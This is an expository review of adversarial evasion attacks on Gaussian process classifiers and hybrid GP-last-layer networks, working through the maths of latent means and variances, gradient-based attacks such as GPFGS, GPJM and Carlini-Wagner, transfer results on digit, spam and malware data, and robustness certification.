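# Adversarial attacks on Gaussian process classifiers and the certification of their robustness

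## How a Gaussian process classifier predicts, and what an attacker wants

A Gaussian process classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes and gives a probability and a measure of uncertainty for each decision. It bases its decisions on an unseen real-valued function, called the latent function. The model starts with a probability distribution over possible latent functions, narrows it using training data, and converts the function's likely values at a new input into a class probability. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, list prostate cancer prediction, the prognosis of cracks in welds and brain-computer interfaces among the uses.

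Small, deliberate changes to an input can fool Gaussian process (GP) classifiers, as they can fool neural networks. Some research builds attacks and checks whether the classifier's uncertainty reveals them. Other research computes guaranteed bounds on the classifier's output for any change an attacker makes within a stated range. Both depend on how a GP turns data into a probability.

### The latent function and its kernel

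The lecture notes *Gaussian Processes* (Rasmussen, 2023) define a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a Gaussian distribution. Each possible input x has one variable, the function value f(x), and the values at any ten inputs follow a ten-dimensional Gaussian. A GP is therefore a distribution over whole functions. Its mean function gives the average value at each input, and most authors set it to zero before training. Its kernel, a function k(x, x′), specifies the rest of the distribution by giving the covariance between the values at two inputs, or loosely, how similar the inputs are.

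The papers on attacks and guarantees mostly use the RBF kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and ℓ is the length-scale, the distance over which similarity fades. Identical inputs have similarity 1. Similarity drops to 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two, and 0.0003 at four. Many versions multiply the expression by a constant, the signal variance, which sets how widely the function ranges. With that constant at 1, f(x) has variance 1 everywhere before training.

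As the length-scale shrinks towards zero, the model treats all points as unrelated, so the training data carry no information about new inputs. As it grows without limit, the model treats all inputs as alike. Nickisch and Rasmussen describe both extremes as ignorance with respect to the data, and warn that a short length-scale risks overfitting and a long one underfitting. In practice, people usually pick the length-scale that maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels.

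### The latent mean and the latent variance

Suppose first that the training targets are real numbers: N inputs x₁, …, x_N with noisy measurements y₁, …, y_N of the latent function, where the noise has variance s². This is regression, and here everything has an exact formula. Write K for the N-by-N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, I for the identity matrix, and k(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. After training, f(x) is Gaussian with

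latent mean: m(x) = Σ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where t = (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

latent variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. Each training point contributes a bump centred on itself, upwards or downwards depending on the sign of its weight tᵢ. The variance is the prior variance minus a reduction due to the training data. Near the training points this reduction is large and little variance remains. Far away, the kernel values vanish and the variance returns to its prior value. The targets y do not appear in the variance formula, so in regression with a fixed kernel, the latent variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. Two neighbouring points reduce it by the same amount whether or not their labels agree.

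### Why classification needs an approximation

Because class labels are not noisy measurements of a real number, a GP classifier with two classes, −1 and +1, passes the latent value f(x) through a link function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The probit link is Φ, the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, so the probability of class +1 given f(x) is Φ(f(x)). The other common choice is the logistic function.

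Bayes' rule then multiplies the Gaussian prior by one factor Φ(yᵢ f(xᵢ)) for each training point. Each factor downweights functions for which f(xᵢ) has the wrong sign. The resulting posterior has a single peak, but it is skewed and so no longer Gaussian, and the integrals needed for prediction have no closed form. The usual remedy is to approximate the posterior with a Gaussian. The prediction equations then keep the form given above, with different numbers in them. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) bases its method on this shared form, which lets one procedure cover several kinds of approximation.

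*Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) uses the Laplace approximation for this purpose, finding the peak of the true distribution and fitting a Gaussian to the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) replaces the factor for each label with a Gaussian factor and adjusts these one at a time until the mean and variance of every latent value match those that the exact factor would give. Inducing points make large training sets easier to handle. A small set of points stands in for the full training set, so the computationally demanding matrix has, say, a few hundred rows instead of many thousands. The resulting sparse GP can be combined with either approximation.

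The choice between Laplace and EP matters when the classifier's confidence is used as a warning sign. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, compared both with a slow sampling method that becomes exact as its runs get longer. In high dimensions, the peak of the true distribution stays close to the origin while most of the probability lies elsewhere, so Laplace, which centres its Gaussian on the peak, underestimates the size of the latent values. For one image in a task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s, EP agreed with the sampler and gave one of the classes a probability below 0.1%, while Laplace gave it about 18%. The two methods still had nearly the same error rate on that task, 2.27% for Laplace and 2.21% for EP, so the choice of approximation can change the probabilities heavily while barely affecting the decisions. After a wider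 comparison, Nickisch and Rasmussen recommend EP almost always, unless computing time is very short.

### From latent value to class probability

The class probability is the link function averaged over the Gaussian distribution of the latent value. For the probit link the average has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Φ(f) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable z falls below f. If f is itself Gaussian with mean m and variance v, then z − f is Gaussian with mean −m and variance 1 + v, and the chance that z − f is negative is

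class probability of +1 = Φ( m / √(1 + v) )

The denominator is always at least 1, so it shrinks the latent mean towards zero without changing its sign. Since Φ(0) is one half, increasing the variance moves the class probability towards one half but never past it. With the logistic link, the class probability has no closed form, but Patanè and colleagues prove that variance moves it in the same direction.

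A two-class GP classifier that compares the class probability with one half decides by the sign of the latent mean alone. Kuss and Rasmussen note this when they explain why error rates reveal so little about the quality of the probabilities. It also simplifies the attacker's task. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) point out in *How Wrong Am I?* that an attack has to move the latent mean through zero and can ignore the variance, because no change in variance can flip the decision. This holds for two classes and a threshold of one half. But if a bank blocks a payment only when the probability of fraud exceeds 0.9, extra variance can bring a suspicious payment below that threshold without changing the latent mean.

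### A model with two training points

We can work out these quantities by hand for a small model with one-dimensional inputs and two training points, one at −1 with class −1 and one at +1 with class +1. The kernel is RBF with length-scale 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The model uses the labels directly as regression targets, so it needs neither Laplace nor EP. Nickisch and Rasmussen call this label regression and regard it as a heuristic, though one that still allows valid class probabilities once the resulting mean and variance go into the probit formula.

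The two training points lie a distance 2 apart, so the kernel between them is exp(−2) = 0.135. The matrix K + s²I has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.135 off it. By symmetry the two weights are −c and +c, and the equation for the second point reads 1.1c − 0.135c = 1, which gives c = 1/0.965 = 1.037. The latent mean is therefore

m(x) = 1.037 × (k(x, 1) − k(x, −1))

With a = k(x, 1) and b = k(x, −1), the latent variance works out as

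v(x) = 1 − (a + b)²/2.471 − (a − b)²/1.929

At x = 0.5 the kernel values are a = 0.882 and b = 0.325. The mean is 1.037 × 0.558 = 0.578 and the variance is 1 − 0.590 − 0.161 = 0.249. The class probability is Φ(0.578/√1.249) = Φ(0.517), or about 0.70. The table gives the same quantities at other inputs, along with Φ(m), the class probability if the latent variance were zero.

| Input x | Latent mean | Latent variance | Φ(m) | Class probability of +1 |
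|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.249 | 0.718 | 0.698 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.091 | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Negative inputs mirror these: the mean changes sign, the variance stays the same, and the class probability becomes one minus the value shown.

The latent mean is higher at the input 2 than at 0.5, but so is the variance, and the class probability is lower. Ranking inputs by latent mean can therefore give a different order from ranking them by confidence, even though both lead to the same decision.

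Far from the data, an RBF classifier is unconfident mainly because its kernel values fall to nearly zero, and the latent mean falls with them. At x = 5, this gives a class probability of 0.5001. The variance has little effect on this result. In this model it can never exceed its prior value of 1, so it can at most divide the latent mean by √2. The column for Φ(m), which leaves the variance out, also shows one half.

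### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Grosse and colleagues start from an input x that the classifier gets right and define the adversarial example through the smallest perturbation δ for which the classifier assigns x + δ to a different class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker modifies inputs to a trained model without interfering with its training. It cites altered stop signs that image classifiers mistook for speed limit signs.

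Three norms are standard for measuring how slight a perturbation is. The l0 norm counts the features it changes, the l2 norm is its straight-line length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature. These norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. For example, in an image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an l0 norm of 784, an l2 norm of 2.8 and an l-infinity norm of 0.1. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three. An RBF kernel depends only on the l2 distance, so for a classifier that uses one, the faint change to every pixel moves the image almost three times as far as the single white pixel does.

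The appropriate norm depends on what the attacker can change. Grosse and colleagues used malware data that describe each PDF file by 1,223 yes-or-no features. These features can't change by small amounts, so the natural measure is how many of them change. For camera images, where every pixel may change slightly, l2 and l-infinity make more sense.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. A black-box attacker can still use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, building adversarial examples against it, and trying them on the real target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. Vassilev and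 colleagues defend the assumption of white-box access as a way to test a system against the worst case. The prediction formula of a full GP classifier contains the training inputs, so anyone who steals the model also obtains those inputs.

The perturbation region is the set of inputs that the attacker may reach from a given starting point, usually a box around that point. A certificate is a proof that no input in the region changes the classifier's decision. A failed attack does not prove this, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate also does not show that the decision is correct, since a classifier can mistake a 3 for a 5 everywhere in the box.

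In the two-point model, a short argument is enough to certify robustness. An attacker who starts at x = 0.5 and can move by at most 0.4 can reach any input from 0.1 to 0.9. Every positive number is nearer to +1 than to −1, so k(x, 1) exceeds k(x, −1) and the latent mean is positive throughout this region. The decision is therefore +1 at every one of its infinitely many inputs. With a budget of 0.6, the region includes −0.1, where the decision is −1, so no certificate exists. Real classifiers have hundreds of features and no such symmetry. Patanè and colleagues reduce the problem to finding the smallest and largest class probability over the region. They note that no general method solves this optimisation exactly, so they compute bounds on the two values instead.

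### Why Gaussian processes attracted security researchers

By 2017 defences against adversarial examples had a poor record. Grosse and colleagues wrote that most defences for neural networks were found by trial and error, justified afterwards, and built on hidden assumptions that later attacks exploited. The situation has not changed much since. Vassilev and colleagues observe that cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) still describes robust training of large modern systems as "far from reach", and the theory for provable guarantees as even less advanced.

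A GP classifier looks promising here because its latent mean is a finite sum of smooth bumps with known centres and weights. A formula gives the slope of this sum in any direction, which may make it possible to bound the slope. The same calculation produces both the prediction and its uncertainty. Rasmussen shows that a neural network with one hidden layer and random weights, suitably scaled, becomes a GP as the layer grows wide, which gives some reason to hope that lessons from one carry over to the other. GP classifiers are also reasonably accurate on modest problems. Across four two-class tasks in malware, spam and digit recognition, those of Grosse and colleagues scored between 92.7% and 99.6%, and a small neural network scored between 94.2% and 99.7%.

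Training a GP classifier takes a lot of computation because it requires inverting an N-by-N matrix. The work grows with the cube of N, so doubling the data takes eight times as long. In 2005, Kuss and Rasmussen needed a few minutes for several hundred points. Computers have become much faster since then, but the cubic growth remains. The malware collection holds 439,563 files, and a kernel matrix over all of them would have about 193 billion entries. Inducing points reduce the computation but lose some accuracy. Another option is to condense the input with a neural network and use a GP only as the last layer.

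The larger attraction was the classifier's built-in uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial examples follow a different distribution from ordinary data and so lie further from the training points. Under an RBF kernel, they would then have a higher latent variance, and a defender could reject them for it. In the two-point model, this defence catches some attacks and misses others. An attacker who starts at 0.5 and overshoots to −5 raises the latent variance from 0.249 to 1, which a simple threshold would detect. An attacker who stops at −0.5 also flips the decision, but the latent variance there is 0.249, the same as at the start.

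## Gradient attacks on the latent mean

In the two-point model, the attacker can see that the other class lies to the left. An image with 784 pixels can change in far more directions, and attackers usually choose among them using the gradient, the list of slopes showing how fast a quantity changes with each feature. Grosse and colleagues derived this gradient for GP classifiers and used it to build two attacks.

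### The chain rule, stage by stage

Changing an input x changes the kernel values between x and the training points, which changes the latent mean, which the link function maps to the class probability. By the chain rule, the gradient of the class probability with respect to x is the product of the derivatives of these three steps.

In the middle stage, the latent mean is m(x) = Σ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), so its slope with respect to each kernel value k(x, xᵢ) is the weight tᵢ. Training fixes these weights, and the attacker reads them from the model. Computing them normally involves inverting the kernel matrix. Where sparse features made the matrix impossible to invert, Grosse and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse, which exists for every matrix.

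The slope of the kernel depends on which kernel the model uses. Write x[j] for feature j of the input and xᵢ[j] for the same feature of training point i. For the RBF kernel,

∂k(x, xᵢ)/∂x[j] = (xᵢ[j] − x[j]) k(x, xᵢ) / ℓ²

and so the slope of the latent mean is

∂m/∂x[j] = (1/ℓ²) Σ tᵢ (xᵢ[j] − x[j]) k(x, xᵢ)

An attacker can lower the mean by moving the input towards training points with negative weights or away from those with positive weights. The opposite moves raise it. Nearby points usually dominate the sum. The formula does not distinguish between the two ways of lowering the mean, although only the first moves the input towards the other class.

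The link stage is awkward because the class probability also depends on the latent variance. Grosse and colleagues leave this stage out. Their attacks use only the signs or the ranking of the slopes, so a common positive factor makes no difference, and the variance cannot flip the decision anyway. The probit link shows what the shortcut gives up. Its full gradient is

φ(m/√(1 + v)) × [ ∇m/√(1 + v) − m∇v / (2(1 + v)^(3/2)) ]

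where ∇ stands for the gradient and φ for the standard Gaussian density. On the decision boundary m is zero, the variance term disappears, and the two gradients point the same way. Elsewhere they can disagree, and following the class probability can be worse. In the two-point model, the latent mean peaks at x = 1.20 but the class probability peaks at 1.13, because the variance is already rising there. From 1.15, the downhill direction of the mean is left, towards the boundary. The downhill direction of the class probability is right, away from it.

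### GPFGS and GPJM

GPFGS adapts the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack on neural networks. It computes the gradient of the latent mean at the starting input, keeps only the sign of each component, and shifts every feature by the same amount ε. Each shift is in the direction that raises the mean if the input is in class −1, or lowers it if the input is in class +1. The algorithm then stops without checking whether the label has changed.

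GPJM changes a few features by a large amount. It adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which attacks neural networks in the same way. In each round, it recomputes the gradient and selects the feature with the steepest slope among those it has not yet changed. It sets that feature to an extreme value, 1 or −1 in the published pseudocode, and runs the classifier on the modified input. The attack succeeds if the label flips. Otherwise, it repeats the process with another feature until it reaches a preset limit.

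Suppose an input has three features with slopes 0.2, −0.9 and 0.05, and the attacker wants to lower the mean. GPFGS with ε = 0.1 changes the features by −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, for a predicted drop of 0.115. The third feature accounts for only 0.005 of that drop, but changing it adds as much to the squared distance as changing the second. GPJM would raise the second feature to 1 and leave the others unchanged.

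### Results on four tasks

Grosse and colleagues tested both attacks on the PDF malware collection, a spam collection, and two pairs of MNIST handwritten digits, 3 versus 8 and 1 versus 9. The spam data describe 4,601 emails by 57 features, mostly the frequencies of words and characters. They chose two-class tasks because security decisions usually take that form, and they wanted a mix of yes-or-no and real-valued features. The table gives the percentage of inputs that each classifier still classified correctly when the one-step attack used that classifier's own gradient.

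| Task | GP, ε = 0.01 | GP, ε = 0.1 | GP, ε = 0.4 | Neural network, ε = 0.1 | Neural network, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 versus 8 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 versus 9 | 99.8 | 90.6 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 0.2 |
| Malware | 99.2 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Spam | 60.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Outside spam, the GP classifier keeps much higher accuracy under attack than the network, but this may not mean it is more robust. An attack that reliably crosses the decision boundary drives accuracy towards zero, as FGSM does with the network. On 1 versus 9, the GP classifier's accuracy drops to 51.0% at ε = 0.2 and is still exactly 51.0% at 0.4. Since the two classes are roughly equal in size, this suggests that the classifier is putting every perturbed image into the same class. The same may be happening on the malware data, where 92.5% of the files are benign and a classifier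 that labelled every file benign would have about that accuracy.

GPJM changed few features in the examples that ended up misclassified, averaging 2.76 pixels for 3 versus 8, 1.47 pixels for 1 versus 9, 2.02 features for malware and 6.85 features for spam. JSMA needed fewer changes against the neural network on three of the four tasks, averaging 1.13 pixels for 3 versus 8 and 3.79 features for spam.

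### A latent variable model and its surrogate

Grosse and colleagues also attacked another classifier that contains a GP. A Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM) condenses each input into a few hidden coordinates without using the labels. It assumes that a GP maps these coordinates to the observed features, and training searches for the coordinates that make the data most likely. "Latent" here refers to these coordinates, not to the latent function behind a class probability. A GPLVM does not classify, so they classified the coordinates with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates classes with as wide a margin as it can. They used six coordinates for most tasks and 32 for spam.

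They used a transfer attack instead of deriving a gradient through this combination. Their surrogate, or substitute model, is a neural network that imitates the combination in two parts. The first part learns to map an input to the coordinates that the GPLVM assigns to it, and the second learns to map those coordinates to class labels. Stacked together, the parts form an ordinary network whose gradient the attacker can compute to run FGSM or JSMA.

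These two attacks mostly failed on digits. Even at ε = 0.4, FGSM left the GPLVM classifier 90.3% accurate on 3 versus 8 and 98.8% accurate on 1 versus 9. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses repeated optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, did far better. It has versions for the l0, l2 and l-infinity norms. The l2 version, run on the surrogate, cut accuracy on the two digit pairs to 53.4% and 54.6% respectively. On spam, JSMA alone cut accuracy to 19.3%.

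Training a surrogate network to imitate the GPLVM's hidden coordinates seems to have given little advantage in attacking the GPLVM. An ordinary network trained only on labels worked as well or better for most of these attacks. On 3 versus 8, its FGSM examples at ε = 0.4 reduced the GPLVM classifier's accuracy to 71.6%, compared with 90.3% for the surrogate's examples.

### Which attacks transfer to a GP classifier

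Grosse and colleagues also tested the surrogate's examples on the plain GP classifier, which the surrogate was not trained to imitate. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on these examples. Dashes mark combinations with no reported result.

| Attack run on the surrogate | 3 versus 8 | 1 versus 9 | Malware | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 92.7 |
| Carlini and Wagner, l2 | 53.2 | 56.6 | – | 62.2 |
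| Carlini and Wagner, l-infinity | 94.2 | 99.4 | – | 94.8 |
| JSMA | 93.8 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 21.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 26.4 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 49.0 | 84.0 | 94.8 | 24.7 |

The authors call the l2 attack the most effective against all their GP-based classifiers. This is consistent with the results on digits, where only FGSM with a very large step came close, but JSMA and FGSM were much more effective on spam. The GP classifier correctly classified only 5.8% of the spam inputs that JSMA crafted on the ordinary network. The l-infinity attack barely transferred anywhere, and the l0 attack barely transferred on spam and malware. Almost no attack built on a neural network worked against the malware classifier. Attacks transferred more easily in the opposite direction, with a linear SVM correctly classifying only 21.9% of GPJM's malware examples.

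The choice of surrogate mattered most on 1 versus 9. The l2 attack computed on the imitating network cut the GP classifier's accuracy to 56.6%, while the same attack computed on the ordinary network left it at 99.8%.

The results for adversarial examples built on a linear SVM look like a mistake. All six classifiers for 3 versus 8 had about 48% accuracy on these examples, whether the step size was 0.001 or 0.4. On spam, the same attack raised accuracy to 100% at the larger step sizes. Changing each pixel by 0.001 could hardly halve the accuracy of six different models, so an error in the labels or in the sign of the step seems more likely.

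It is still not known why the l2 attack does well on digits. Grosse and colleagues suspect a link with the RBF kernel, which also measures l2 distance, and propose testing kernels with other norms. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), a study of SVMs, neural networks and other classifiers, gives a more general account. It attributes transfer to the size of the target's gradients, how well they align with the surrogate's, and how variable the loss surface is on which the attacker searches. Poor alignment would explain much of the table, because an RBF classifier's gradient often points in a direction that no neural network's gradient would.

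### Where the gradient misleads

Return to the two-point model, with its training points at −1 and +1, and start the attack at x = 1.8. The kernel values are 0.726 for the point at +1 and 0.020 for the point at −1. The latent mean is 0.732, and its slope is

1.037 × [(1 − 1.8) × 0.726 + (1 + 1.8) × 0.020] = −0.545

The slope is negative, so the mean falls to the right and GPFGS moves that way, away from both the point at +1 and the other class. With ε = 2 it lands on 3.8, where the mean is 0.02 and the label is still +1. A step of the same size to the left reaches −0.2, where the mean is −0.25 and the label has flipped. Any move of more than 1.8 to the left flips the label, but no move to the right does, because the mean is positive for every positive x.

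Taking many small steps does not help. The mean rises until x = 1.20 and then falls, so an attacker who starts beyond 1.20 and takes small steps downhill will keep moving right. Random restarts can help. If the attacker may move up to 2 units either way from 1.8, a random start in that range has a 35% chance of being left of the peak, where going downhill leads to the other class. The chance that ten such starts all fail is only about 1 in 75. In hundreds of dimensions, the starting points that work may make up a far smaller share of the allowed region.

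The same thing happens with real software. *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, a demonstration for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, trains a GP classifier on 100 points in two interlocking crescents, then attacks it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated gradient steps and moves the input back into the perturbation region whenever it leaves. Many attempts fail because, according to the accompanying notes, the gradients "point away from the data in all directions".

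### When the slope vanishes

A second problem arises far from the data, where the latent mean is nearly flat. A single training point at distance r contributes a slope of size r/ℓ² × exp(−r²/2ℓ²), times its weight. This is greatest at a distance of one length-scale, where it equals 0.61/ℓ. It falls to 0.0013/ℓ at four length-scales and to about 2 × 10⁻²¹/ℓ at ten. An attack whose steps are proportional to the slope therefore stalls far from the data. GPFGS keeps moving because it uses only the signs of the gradient, but the nearest training points determine those signs almost entirely. These points usually belong to the input's own class, so the attack moves away from them, and the other class has almost no influence on the direction.

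The classifier for the digits 3 and 8 had latent means close to zero even before it was attacked. Grosse and colleagues report an average size of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ on ordinary test images, so the class probabilities differ from one half only around the ninth decimal place. The classifier was still right 94.4% of the time because the predicted class depends only on the sign of the latent mean. GPFGS with ε = 0.2 reduced the average size almost a thousandfold, to 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, as expected from the gradient, but accuracy stayed at 94.4% because the means did not cross zero.

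An experiment on SVMs shows how much this depends on the length-scale. An SVM with an RBF kernel uses the same weighted sum of kernel values as a GP classifier, plus a constant. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained such SVMs to tell 1s from 2s and gave a gradient attack 30 steps to turn each 1 into a 2. In terms of the length-scale, their results run as follows:

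| Length-scale | Accuracy without attack (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 2.2 | 99.8 | 90.1 |
| 2.0 | 99.5 | 36.3 |
| 1.0 | 98.6 | 1.5 |

As the kernel's length-scale shortens, the attack goes from certain success to almost certain failure, while accuracy hardly changes. Han and Rubinstein attribute this to a gap between the classes. Once the closest training points of opposite classes lie further apart than the kernel reaches, an input that moves away from its own class ends up in a region between the two where the latent mean is flat. They recommend a carefully chosen short length-scale as a defence against gradient descent.

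Their next experiment gives good reason to doubt that defence. With all ten digits and a length-scale of 1.0, gradient descent succeeded on about 24% of inputs. They then attacked the ratio of the current class's score to the runner-up's, which rewards approaching another class as well as leaving the present one. This attack succeeded on 100% of inputs against the same kind of SVM, and its successful examples needed about the same total change (17.8 against 17.7), so the earlier low success rate was due to a weak attack. The ratio attack reached only 71.2% on another digit collection, where the runner-up's score was always negative, and it doesn't work with two classes, because one score is then the negative of the other.

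### Better directions and later attacks

Several attacks on two-class GP classifiers avoid the trap at x = 1.8 by choosing the direction differently. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) tried to turn a confidently classified 0 into an equally confident 1, or the reverse, which is harder than just flipping the label. Setting the pixels with the steepest gradients to extreme values often took the image so far from the training data that the latent mean moved back towards zero, and the attack never reached the required confidence. They still used the gradient to choose each pixel, but then searched the pixel's whole range for the best value. For some images, changing five pixels was enough. An adapted version of Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack did worse, perhaps because it also relies on the local gradient to decide which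 pixels to keep.

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, use an attack that needs no gradient. It moves the input a fixed distance in a straight line towards the nearest training point of the other class. From x = 1.8 it moves left and flips the label once the distance exceeds 1.8. They tested it on photographs with 150,528 values each, where the nearest image of the other class was about 90 units away on average. Even with their longest length-scale, 5, the kernel value across that distance is around 10⁻⁷⁰, so a gradient would have given almost no information about where the other class was. The attack still had a direction to follow, but its step of 10 units was too short to change the label of most images.

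A compromise is to keep the gradient but add a term to the attacker's objective. Northeastern University's *Lecture5 Notes* describe one that rewards moving into regions where benign training examples are dense. In the two-point model, the attacker could minimise the latent mean minus λ times a bump centred on the other class at −1. At x = 1.8, with a bump as wide as the kernel, λ has to exceed about 10 before the attack moves left. If the bump is three times as wide, λ = 3 is enough. The attacker needs some examples of the target class, which it can take from the training points that a GP classifier stores.

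Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) later replaced the single step with a full optimisation in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. Their attack, designed to produce confident errors without raising the latent variance, succeeded on 100% of inputs, on tasks that included spam and the same two digit pairs. The classifiers were newly trained, so the result doesn't show that the attack would have succeeded against the earlier ones, but it does make the high accuracies under GPFGS poor evidence of robustness.

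*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends gradient attacks to more models by using random samples from the prediction instead of a formula for it. The attacker chooses a target value for an average over the predictions, such as the expected price of a wine. The gradient of the squared error is twice the current error times the gradient of the average. The attack estimates these two factors from separate sets of samples, because using the same set for both would bias their product. It then takes many small steps and returns to the perturbation region whenever it leaves.

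The attack was tested on linear regression and on Bayesian neural networks (BNNs), which put a probability distribution over a network's weights. Against a small BNN that rated wines, an l2 perturbation of 0.5 was enough to reach the target value, while a one-step FGSM-style attack needed a larger perturbation and was less stable. The original attack worked nearly as well when the attacker did not know the network's architecture, but lost some accuracy with only a third of the training data.

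The method would also apply to a GP classifier, since sampling from one is easy. But it still follows the local slope of the prediction, so starting from x = 1.8 with small steps, it would move right and converge at a class probability just above one half.

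## Attacks on neural networks with a Gaussian process as the last layer

Straight-line distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. A handwritten 3 shifted a few pixels to the left may be further from the original than an 8 in the same position. A hybrid network avoids this problem by computing features with a neural network and applying the GP's kernel to those features. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) built and attacked such networks in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*. They hoped to combine the accuracy of a neural network with the low confidence that an RBF classifier has far from its data. They also followed up an earlier suggestion that shallow RBF networks resist FGSM but generalise badly.

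### From pixels to class probabilities

Their network for MNIST digits has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and two fully connected layers, which condense the result into 100 features. Write h(x) for these features. The GP has one latent function for each of the ten digits, and its kernel compares features instead of pixels:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²)

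A hundred inducing points in feature space stand in for the 55,000 training images. For each latent function, training finds a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at these points, with mean μ and covariance S. Write K_Z for the matrix of kernel values between inducing points and k_Z(x) for the kernel values between x and each of them. With a(x) = K_Z⁻¹ k_Z(x), the prediction is

latent mean: m(x) = a(x)ᵀ μ

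latent variance: v(x) = k(x, x) − a(x)ᵀ (K_Z − S) a(x)

A function called the robustmax then turns ten latent values into class probabilities. It gives probability 1 − β to the class with the highest latent value and divides β equally among the other nine. Since the latent values are uncertain, the model averages this rule over their distributions. If q_j is the chance that latent function j is the highest, class j gets the probability

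p_j = (1 − β) q_j + (β/9)(1 − q_j)

Bradshaw and colleagues usually set β to 0.001, so no class gets a probability below about 0.00011. This limits the penalty for any single mistake in training.

End-to-end training adjusts the network's weights, the inducing points and the GP's other parameters together to maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound is the expected log probability of the training labels, minus a penalty for moving the distributions at the inducing points away from the prior. Training a 40-layer hybrid from random weights failed on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, so the researchers first trained it with an ordinary output layer. They attacked a shallower CIFAR-10 network with 50 features, which they trained from scratch.

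### Gradients and the adapted l2 attack

Choosing the highest of ten fixed numbers gives an attacker no useful gradient, because a tiny change usually leaves the same number on top. The hybrid network avoids this because each q_j changes smoothly with the latent means and variances. The chain rule therefore runs all the way from the class probabilities to the pixels. For one latent mean, the gradient is

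∇m(x) = J(x)ᵀ × (1/ℓ²) Σ wᵢ (zᵢ − h(x)) kᵢ

Here zᵢ is an inducing point, kᵢ is its kernel value with x, wᵢ is its entry in K_Z⁻¹μ, and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The sum has the same form as the gradient for a plain GP classifier, with features in place of pixels. The new factor is J(x), which determines how far a small change in the pixels moves the features.

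FGSM needs nothing more than this gradient. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack also needs the logits, the raw scores Z_j that an ordinary network feeds into its softmax output. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), where f = Z_l − max Z_j

Here l is the correct class and the maximum is over the other classes. The label flips when f becomes negative, and the attack searches for a constant c that only just makes f negative.

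Because a hybrid network has no logits, Bradshaw and colleagues calculated the logit differences that a softmax network with the same class probabilities would have had. Each of these equals the difference between the logarithms of the two class probabilities, so the researchers in effect replaced f with log p_l − max log p_j.

### Results on digits and photographs

They ran the l2 attack on 1,000 images from each collection.

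| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error without attack, plain network (%) | 1.0 | 23.1 |
| Test error without attack, hybrid network (%) | 0.7 | 22.5 |
| Failed attacks on the plain network | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attacks on the hybrid network | 381 | 207 |
| Average extra length of successful perturbations on the hybrid | 0.529 | 0.071 |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 lengths are not directly comparable, because the MNIST pixels ran from −1 to 1 and the CIFAR-10 pixels from 0 to 1. On the CIFAR-10 scale, the MNIST difference would be about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the change from turning one black pixel white. The CIFAR-10 difference is equivalent to changing about 109 pixels by one brightness level out of 256. For a photograph of a deer, the attack needed a perturbation of length 0.04 against the plain network and 0.08 against the hybrid, and even the larger change was hard to see.

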